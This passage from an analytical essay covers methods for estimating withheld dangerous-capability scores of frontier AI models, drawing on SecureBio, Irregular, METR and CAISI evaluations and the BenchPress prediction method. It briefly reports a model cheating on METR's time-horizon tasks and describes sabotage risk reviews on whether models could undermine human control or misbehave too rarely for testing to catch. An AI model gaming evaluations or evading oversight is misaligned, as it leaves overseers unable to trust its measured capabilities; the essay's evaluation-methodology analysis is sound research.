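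On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 Pro had a refusal-corrected score of 63.2% and GPT-5.2 had 56.2%. Each refused about 16% of the questions.

- GPT-5.2 Pro: 0.84 × 63.2 ≈ 53, so the range is about 53% to 69%.
- GPT-5.2: 0.84 × 56.2 ≈ 47, so the range is about 47% to 63%.

Pro is probably better than GPT-5.2, although their ranges overlap and these scores alone do not prove it. GPT-5.2 could only match Pro if it were about 37 points more accurate than Pro on the refused questions, which seems unlikely for two such closely related models. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since SecureBio gives Pro's score a margin of 3.8 points.

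Refusals matter much more on the pathogen test. The range for Opus 4 is over 90 points wide, so we can infer almost nothing about its performance on the whole test from its high refusal-corrected score. If GPT-5.4's refusal-corrected score was 65%, just above GPT-5.5's, its range would run from 42% to 77%, and we could not tell which of the two would score higher if both answered every question.

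A refusal-corrected score differs from A by r(p − q), so it is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the refused questions. Models refuse questions that seem dangerous, and there is no reason to expect these to be of average difficulty. If a model refuses 35% of a test, scores 65% on the rest, and would have scored 45% on the refused part, its refusal-corrected score is seven points too high.

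Comparing two models is harder still if they refuse different questions, because their scores then cover different sets of questions. An evaluator could solve this by scoring both models only on the questions both answered. Outsiders usually can't, because SecureBio releases only summary statistics to stop developers from optimising for particular questions.

The correction also assumes that a refusal contains no useful answer. In SecureBio's agentic tests, where a model uses tools to complete a longer task, GPT-5.5 refused 23% of the samples in one task but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. In another task, it stated a refusal in every run but still scored above zero. The refusal-corrected score excludes all of these runs, even though they show some ability. If the evaluator gave credit for work submitted after a refusal, the raw score is a better lower bound.

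When a developer publishes both raw and refusal-adjusted scores, readers can calculate the refusal rate. On OpenAI's own test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, Astra scored 48.44% raw and 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. If OpenAI counted refusals as wrong in the raw score, Astra refused 1 − 48.44/63.46, or about 24%, of the questions. Its accuracy without refusals would then be between 48% and 72%. Even the bottom of that range is above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, so the refusals don't change whether Astra exceeds it. For SecureBio's knowledge tests of Astra, the card gives only refusal-adjusted scores, so readers can't calculate a range without the refusal rates.

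The bounds can also help explain a discrepancy in GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio. SecureBio's June report puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The April report gives 53.2%, with refusals on 4.9% of samples. Even if GPT-5.5 had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored about 58%, so refusals are unlikely to be the main explanation. SecureBio may have used another version of GPT-5.5 or a different set-up in June. Anyone using GPT-5.5 as an anchor model needs to decide which score matches the conditions of the missing result.

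Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this uncertainty. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused one of SecureBio's most sensitive agentic tasks outright, so the result didn't show how capable it was. The helpful-only version set a new record on the same task. However, removing refusals can slightly change other abilities. On two of OpenAI's biological prediction tests, Astra scored 0.40 and 0.42, while a helpful-only version scored 0.35 and 0.45. A helpful-only score is a good central estimate for the released model, to within a few points.

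### Irregular's cyber tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of hacking tasks. The newest, FrontierCyber, uses real, current software and hardware. Irregular plants no weaknesses in the targets, so a model may have to find a flaw that nobody knew about. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
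|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned these difficulty levels in advance, and the first three do not match how hard the challenges were for the models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. If the Hard results were missing, extrapolating from Easy and Medium would probably underestimate Astra's performance.

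The older sets leave less room for improvement. On Irregular's short, self-contained tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% in network attacks and 85% in vulnerability research, and Astra reached 100% in both. The two models scored almost the same at evading detection, at 51% and 52%. On longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. The gain depends heavily on the test, so none of these differences can be used as an estimate of Astra's overall improvement in cyber capabilities.

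Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating and with Astra's success on Zero Energy, but the evaluators may define "hardened" differently. A reader who knew only OpenAI's rating would probably have overestimated Astra's success on Irregular's hardest targets.

### What a reviewer reveals about hidden material

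METR sometimes provides a judgement when a score would be unreliable. Its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) therefore did not rely on the measurement and instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This is a form of imputation, although METR gave no numerical uncertainty.

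METR also reviews developers' risk reports, including passages that the public cannot read. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to undermine human control in ways that lead to catastrophe. METR assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether the redactions were material. It used "material" both for redactions that bear on its substantive disagreements with the report and for those that bear on its assessment of the report's claims.

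METR found that only two kinds of hidden material mattered to its assessment: estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It agreed that Anthropic should keep the specifics secret but recommended summarising them, and Anthropic added some information to the public version. METR examined five redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, and found they had little influence on its conclusions.

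A reviewer's statement that a hidden result does not change a safety conclusion narrows the result's possible values only if we know which values would have changed the reviewer's mind. Suppose we estimate from outside scores that a withheld score is about 50%, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 points. A reviewer who has seen the score attests that it does not change the conclusion that the model is safe, and we know that any score over 60% would have changed it. We can then rule out scores above 60%, which lowers the estimate to about 47% and the standard deviation to 8 points.

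METR does not publish cut-offs of this kind. It bases its conclusions on many pieces of evidence, so a single hidden number could be surprisingly high without changing the overall conclusion. Describing a hidden result as "not material" therefore does not mean it was low. The statement is more useful for ruling out an extreme result than for estimating an ordinary one.

The Opus 4.6 review also describes Anthropic's test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic had reported only that it failed to bring out the model's full ability. When METR asked about the score, Anthropic confirmed privately that it was low. This helps estimate the score Anthropic measured, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do with better elicitation.

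A developer can also state how its unpublished results compare with an evaluator's published ones. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. If so, the outside result is a reasonable central estimate for the internal one, though we don't know how large a difference OpenAI would have considered a contradiction. OpenAI also filled in an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

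These answers can be wrong even if the developer gives them in good faith. During the 2025 review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees, but it had interviewed only one by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

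Outside evidence can support a conclusion even when the developer's evidence does not. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey in which it counted one missing response as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, indicated that the model was not capable enough.

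External reviews of this kind are not yet routine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the company's August 2026 risk report but did not.

### Limits on independence

Evaluators depend on developers for access before release, and developers set conditions. METR's report on GPT-5, excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, opens with a note that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website, but it attached the same note to its later reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic went further with the Opus 4.6 review and had a general right to veto publication.

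METR replies that the companies used these powers narrowly. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report was to protect confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from the GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Anthropic's review led METR to reword one minor point about how training had changed between two models.

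OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. I think the published findings are still good evidence, because METR's account of the changes is specific and the reports contain plenty of criticism. Reports that are never published are a bigger concern when estimating missing results.

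METR limited the companies' control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four had the right to approve the text, but each could redact non-public information about itself, or leave the project silently before approving any of that information for publication. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its need for good relationships had led it to leave out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant, and to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. Estimating one developer's missing result from another's requires such comparisons.

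Payment is a smaller problem for METR, which accepts free model access and tokens but no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses whether it received funding, and refuses funding that depends on the results. These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular finding, but an evaluator may still worry about not being invited back.

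When evaluators have a model only briefly, they can run existing tests but often can't repeat failed runs or build better tools for it, so their scores are more likely to understate what it can do. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for at most six working days, and Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 for only a week. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, so longer access is feasible.

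### Proposals for deeper access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, evaluators can query the model and receive basic information about it. The second adds limited access to the model's internal workings, the ability to train it further on the evaluators' own data, and more information about the developer's tests. At the third, evaluators can examine and alter the model's internal states and read the developer's full evaluation reports.

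The first level of access can already include a helpful-only model and the option to turn off filters, so evaluators can solve the refusal problem without deep access. Further training at the second level could bring out abilities that prompting misses, which would make the upper estimate more reliable. With the developer's full reports, evaluators could often read the missing score instead of imputing it.

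Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or methods of getting past safeguards, and developers would need staff to supervise them. A longer test period may delay a release or produce results for a checkpoint that differs from the final model. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage the security risks by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator sees, as other industries do.

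*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine whole companies as well as individual models. It proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the first. According to the paper, the leading developers should aim for the second level soon, with auditors getting more access to private information and relying less on the company's word, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and could benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposed rules would constrain those organisations too.

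A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund to weaken the financial tie between evaluator and developer. The money would still come from the industry, but an evaluator would depend less on any one company.

Giving auditors very deep access may not give the public more numbers. Brundage and colleagues would allow auditors to publish summaries while sending the full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Readers could trust the verdict more but might still have to estimate the missing score. SecureBio's publication rules address this more directly. It plans to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and it does not let developers redact results to hide a model's performance. It still withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and it states whether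 the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

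## Public benchmark scores and leaderboards

When neither a government institute nor an independent evaluator has published a dangerous capability score for a model, its general benchmark scores are usually still available, because developers advertise results in mathematics, coding, science and web search at launch, and leaderboard operators add more afterwards. These scores are some evidence about the missing result, since a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most others.

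In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) measured how well public scores predict one another. The two Microsoft researchers built BenchPress, a method that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from those already published.

### How scores move together

Zeng and Papailiopoulos took scores from release posts, system cards and technical reports, followed up every other model those documents mentioned, and then searched leaderboards such as LiveBench and ARC Prize. They put the results in a table of models by benchmarks. After merging near-duplicates, they kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The final table, from May 2026, covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%).

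A table has rank 2 if two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark can reproduce it. Real scores never fit exactly, but we can look for the number of factors, meaning numbers per model and per benchmark, that gives the best predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, and two gave the lowest error. In small blocks of the table with no gaps, they found that two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation. The blocks are weaker evidence than the hidden scores. The one with the most benchmarks covers 13 of them but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

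The larger factor tracks general capability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank highest, and models with about a billion parameters rank near the bottom. The other factor separates domains, with coding and long documents towards one end and web search and competition mathematics towards the other. If a dangerous capability test behaves like an ordinary benchmark, a model's position on these two factors should predict much of its score on that test.

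### BenchPress step by step

BenchPress fills a missing cell in four steps.

1. Convert each percentage score *s* to its logit, log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). Scores bunch together near 0% and 100%, and the logit spreads them out. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is the same distance as going from 90% to about 93%.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes hard and easy benchmarks comparable.
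3. Predict the standardised score by adding an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a rank-2 term to the overall average.
4. Undo the standardisation and the logit to get a percentage.

The prediction for model *m* on benchmark *b* in the third step is

x(m,b) = A + [A(m) − A] + [A(b) − A] + u₁(m)v₁(b) + u₂(m)v₂(b)

Here A is the average of all known entries, A(m) is the model's average and A(b) is the benchmark's. The *u* values are the model's two factors, and the *v* values show how strongly the benchmark responds to each. BenchPress solves for the *u* and *v* values alternately, holding one set fixed each time, and applies a small penalty to discourage extreme values. It repeats this from ten random starting points and averages the results.

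After the second step, every benchmark averages zero, so A and A(b) are also zero, and the prediction is the model's average standing plus the rank-2 term. Suppose models average a logit of 0 (50%) on some benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1. A new model is typically 1.2 standard deviations above average, but the rank-2 term is −0.2 because the model is a little weaker at this kind of task. Its predicted logit is 1.0, a score of 73%.

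### Accuracy on hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores at random and predicted them from the rest of the data. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. With a larger table from August 2026, covering 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.43 points. On two collections of scores assembled by other groups, the method also did better than guessing each benchmark's median.

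Some errors are much larger than the median. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated intervals meant to contain the true score 90% of the time, and these were about 27 points wide. A prediction of 45% would therefore have a range of roughly 31% to 59%. On OpenAI's protocol troubleshooting test, that range would include the 36.4% threshold, so a reader could not tell whether the model scored above or below it.

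New models are harder to predict because the table contains nothing about them until someone publishes their first scores. To simulate this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released in 2025 and predicted each one's results using only older models and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The last of these figures probably understates the error in estimating a missing score, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table. With ten known, the pool contains ten zeros and 11 real errors, so the paper's median of 0.5 points is the smallest real error, and the other ten could be much larger. The zeros affect the median less for models with many scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had at least 65, and their median errors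 with ten known scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points. An error of about five points is more realistic for a benchmark similar to those in the table.

A language model can make similar predictions. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave it the scores of five similar models along with the names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, its median error was 4.70 points, slightly worse than BenchPress. Some of the advantage from names may come from published scores in GPT-5.5's training data. Withheld scores have not been published, so the error without names is the safer guide to how well GPT-5.5 would predict them.

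### What makes a score hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 characteristics of models and benchmarks that might affect prediction error, and eight clearly did. A benchmark's scores are easier to predict when they vary little between models, when many models have been tested on it, and when another benchmark closely tracks it. A model's scores are easier to predict when it is a reasoning model, scores highly, has many known scores, resembles another model in the table, and came out soon after the models used for comparison.

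Dangerous capability results only partly meet these conditions. The models that matter most are high-scoring reasoning models with plenty of public scores. However, few models have comparable scores on any one dangerous capability test, partly because developers change their tests between cards. In one experiment, BenchPress had only five models' scores on the target benchmark, and intervals meant to contain the true score 80% of the time were 32 points wide. With 20 scores, the intervals narrowed to 23 points.

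A model far ahead of every other model in the table is also a problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that a rival method, observational scaling laws, is better suited to predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker ones. On their own table, though, even the better version of that method was less accurate than BenchPress, with a median error of 5.94 points.

Removing every benchmark in the same category as the target made no detectable difference to the error. A cyber score can therefore be estimated without other cyber scores, for example from a mathematics benchmark that tracks it closely. But the close relationship has to be established first, and correlations from a handful of models are unreliable evidence of it. Two benchmarks in the table, one of professional tasks and one of web search, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both, and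 all five were frontier models that differed mainly in overall strength.

### Cyber and safety tests in the table

Very few of the table's 133 benchmarks test dangerous capabilities, and none tests virology or work with pathogens. The clearest example is CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. On the factor that separates domains, CyberGym is closer to web search and competition mathematics than to coding. This suggests that coding scores could be a misleading substitute for a missing cyber score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not report BenchPress's error on CyberGym, so it is unclear whether the overall median error of 4.6 points holds for cyber tests.

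The table also includes a safety suite, which scores how safely models behave rather than what they can do. It is the hardest benchmark to predict from any other single benchmark. Its best match is HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a correlation of 0.62, while the median benchmark's best match has a correlation of 0.97. The suite is also among the benchmarks that depend least on general capability. General benchmarks may also predict biology scores poorly when a model's refusals are left in place, because those scores depend partly on how often the model refuses.

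BenchPress accepts user-supplied tables, so an evaluator with virology scores for enough models could add them as a column, hide some, and measure the error in predicting them. Until someone does this, applying the 4.6-point figure to virology is an extrapolation.

### From published scores to withheld ones

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid only published scores, because they needed the true values to calculate the error. Their results show how well BenchPress recovers published scores, but provide no direct evidence about scores that developers withheld. If developers choose which scores to withhold based on the results, the errors on those scores could be larger and mostly in one direction.

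More advanced methods have the same limitation. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, note that classical methods for filling in tables assume entries are missing at random. They trained a neural network, MatrixFormer, on artificial tables with many patterns of gaps, including some where values were missing not at random. It did better than a standard regression method on an early version of the BenchPress scores but worse on two other sets of benchmark results. This training could help if developers' choices about which scores to publish resemble one of the artificial patterns, but testing whether they do would still require withheld scores.

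The share of scores that came from outsiders is also unclear. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write in their methods that roughly half came from a source other than the model's own provider, but in one chart's caption they attribute roughly four in five to the provider's own materials. Developers often publish scores for rivals' models next to their own, so the two figures could be compatible if the chart counts all developers' documents together, but the caption does not describe the count that way. Under either figure, many of the scores came from developers, and when sources disagreed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos preferred the release post to the system card and the system card to a leaderboard.

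Learning from developers' own scores is partly an advantage for imputation, because the missing number is also a developer score and the method should produce something close to what the developer would have reported. But the estimate is less independent than it may appear. If developers choose favourable settings for the benchmarks they advertise, the prediction will be inflated too. Developers may also run dangerous capability tests on a helpful-only model or with a different harness, in which case the public scores describe a slightly different system.

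### What the shared factors measure

A factor can predict scores well without measuring a capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the dominant factor in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, appeared to stand in for model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and predictions for benchmarks outside the original set were more accurate than those from observational scaling laws.

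For most benchmarks the distinction makes little practical difference, because larger models usually score higher, but it could matter a great deal in biology. Suppose two developers train models of the same size with nearly identical general scores, but one removes virology papers from the training data. A method that relies on the general factor would predict the same virology score for both. The second factor in BenchPress might not correct this, because it was defined without any virology tests.

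Two factors may also be too few to tell the best models apart. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated an effective number of dimensions for several leaderboards. For *k* benchmarks, the formula is

d = k² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

where the λ values are the eigenvalues of the benchmarks' correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. If all the benchmarks rise and fall together exactly, *d* is 1. If they are unrelated, *d* is *k*.

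For a set of 12 benchmarks, Wang found 2.1 dimensions among all 295 models but 4.8 among the better half. Weak and strong models differ on nearly everything, so a table that includes both makes the general factor look dominant. Strong models are closer in overall ability, so their particular strengths and weaknesses account for more of the variation among them. The pattern did not hold for a broader set of 31 benchmarks, which had about 7.1 dimensions across 49 frontier models but 5.7 among the better half.

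Wang's result is consistent with the finding that two factors predict best, because a third factor could be real and still make predictions worse. BenchPress would have to estimate 217 more values, one for each model and one for each benchmark, from a table that is mostly empty. But using only two factors causes errors where models differ in ways those factors cannot capture, and these differences often determine which frontier model is ahead.

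Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six and compared the rankings. In 92% of 500 trials, the model that led on one set did not lead on the other. BenchPress is also unreliable for close comparisons. It put 92.1% of pairs in the right order when their true scores were at least five points apart, but only 83.8% when Zeng and Papailiopoulos included closer pairs. These percentages are medians across benchmarks, but if we treat them as simple shares of all the pairs, BenchPress correctly ordered only 56% of pairs less than five points apart, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

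### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and published a system card for Thinking only. Pro is a more expensive option that takes longer over each answer. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) found no dangerous capability results for Pro and used Pro's general benchmark scores instead.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
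|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 44.4% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 85.9% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 83.3% | 68.8% |

Based on these scores, Mahajan and a co-author expected GPT-5.4 Pro to lead on the Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio's agentic biology tasks. They reasoned that performance on both depends on broad knowledge and academic reasoning, and improves when a model uses more compute to answer.

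GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are sensible choices, and they were the first two benchmarks chosen by Zeng and Papailiopoulos's procedure for selecting a small set that predicts scores on the rest. Scores on them show that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably among the best models at virology, but not that it was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models practically tied on GPQA Diamond, and Gemini led on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which is probably the closest match to a test of virology knowledge. GPT-5.4 Pro led clearly only on abstract puzzles, which involve no biology, and on tests with tools, where the developers may have used different tools.

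SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 the following month gives another reason to doubt the prediction. It describes GPT-5.5 as the first OpenAI model to outscore every human expert on the virology test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done this, so the ordinary GPT-5.4 probably scored lower than Gemini. For the prediction to be right, the Pro option had to raise GPT-5.4's score enough to make up the difference.

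After publication, readers pointed out that OpenAI had followed the same practice since o3-pro and that others had already complained about it. Mahajan and the co-author added a correction saying they now thought Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software that produces several lines of reasoning and combines them or picks the best. They therefore suggested calling GPT-5.4 Pro the leading "system" instead of the leading "model". They kept their recommendations because people who want to misuse AI can use the whole system and OpenAI marketed Pro as more capable.

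### The base model as a proxy

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains why the company does not publish a full set of results for each Pro option. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel, and OpenAI generally treats the base model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. This explanation is about GPT-5.5, but it fits what OpenAI did with GPT-5.4.

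OpenAI applied the exception earlier, with GPT-5. Mahajan and a co-author quote the GPT-5 card, in which OpenAI explained that it had tested the Pro version on biology because the base model was close to the High threshold and parallel computing could raise some scores. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI considered doing the same for GPT-5.4 Pro or ran tests that it did not publish.

We can check the proxy argument against the few biology tests that have scores for both options. SecureBio's World Class Bio has scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro. The GPT-5.5 card has several more pairs, and OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* gives another for GPT-5.6 Sol on biological data-analysis problems. The last column uses the same logit scale as BenchPress.

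| Test | Model | Base | Pro | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Class Bio | GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 63.2% | 7.0 | 0.29 |
| Biochemistry knowledge | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% | 39.3% | 6.9 | 0.30 |
| DNA sequence design | GPT-5.5 | 13.8% | 16.5% | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| GeneBench-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 31.5% | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| Protein binding | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 | – |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than the base option on every test except protein binding, where both scored almost nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that Pro has roughly ten times the computing budget per answer, so these gains are modest. The base score is three to seven points too low as a central estimate of the Pro score on the first four tests, so it works better as an approximate lower bound.

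The World Class Bio result is less certain than the table suggests. SecureBio gives margins of ±3.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro and ±0.8 for GPT-5.2 but does not define them, beyond noting that each score comes from at least ten runs. The conclusion depends on what the margins are:

- If they are standard errors, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.6 to 14.6 points, and there might be no gain at all.
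- If they are 95% intervals, the gain is between about 3 and 11 points.
- If they are standard deviations across ten runs, the gain is between about 4.6 and 9.4 points.

Pro is better under two of the three readings, and probably better under the third. All three leave out the uncertainty from refusals. The similar gain in biochemistry makes it more likely that the difference is real, although it involves a different model and test.

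A difference of a few percentage points matters most when the base model scores close to a threshold. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. Using the base result as a proxy would have wrongly placed Pro below the experts too. The margin may have been a single question, since 49 correct answers out of 60 is 81.67% and 48 is 80%. OpenAI caught the difference because, under its policy, it had tested Pro separately. The policy works only if the company notices which results are close and publishes what it finds.

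Adding the gains in the table to a base model's score gives a better estimate for GPT-5.4 Pro than either the proxy or the general benchmarks. SecureBio reports a refusal-corrected score of 57.2% for GPT-5.4 on World Class Bio. Adding between 0.13 and 0.30 logits gives about 60% to 64% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro's gain on the same test favours the upper end. The full uncertainty is wider because this range reflects only the spread among four pairs, but the estimate uses a score from the right domain and an earlier version of the same product. An equivalent estimate for virology would need scores for a base and Pro pair on the virology test.

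Anyone with access to a model can also test it directly. Mahajan discovered the gap in OpenAI's reporting after accidentally spending $6,000 to run GPT-5.2 Pro on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. The model scored 78.3% without tools on the figure-interpretation tasks, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. Mahajan and the co-author recommend that a team of one to three people run a standard set of dangerous capability tests on every major model released without a substantive system card. For closed models, the team would have to deal with the public service's refusals and filters.

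## Outside tests of open-weight models

Refusals and filters are much less of an obstacle when the developer has released the model's weights. Outsiders can download the model, keep the same version, choose the settings, and repeat a test without asking anyone. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US institute CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not alter the model between runs or put filters in front of it.

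*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models. That conclusion seems too strict for imputation, because an institute with access to a fixed checkpoint of a closed model can still produce a usable score, though few others can repeat the test. The main drawback of open weights is the cost of running them. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each.

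Developers also control who can use a model until they publish its weights. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, it let only selected security partners use the model, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### The missing cyber results for GLM-5.2

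Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with coding scores but no cyber scores. A month later, CAISI published cyber scores for the model from two public tests.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark measures progress with 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, a score that includes partial progress and so is not the share of vulnerabilities it fully exploited. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which covers a slightly later test, reports that GLM-5.2 never achieved a full exploit.

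GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. The standard error was 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 45%. CAISI combined the cyber results and judged the model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

Two other evaluators reached much the same conclusion with different tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with lower reliability. Their agreement makes it unlikely that an error in CAISI's setup produced the result.

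Any of these scores could be far from what Z.ai would have published, because the company could have chosen a different test. Z.ai's model card for the successor, *GLM-5.3*, includes some cyber scores for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 nearly matches the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 on CyberGym (77.2% against 78.1%) but is far behind it on ExploitBench (24.4% against 40.0%). CAISI's report supplies the missing information about GLM-5.2's cyber capability, but it would have been a poor basis for guessing the company's CyberGym score.

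### Checking the setup

Testers who run a model on their own servers can make mistakes that lower its score. To check for these, CAISI first repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, the science test GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, and reproduced both results. CAISI also wanted to know whether compression had damaged the model. It was running a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which it chose because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users.

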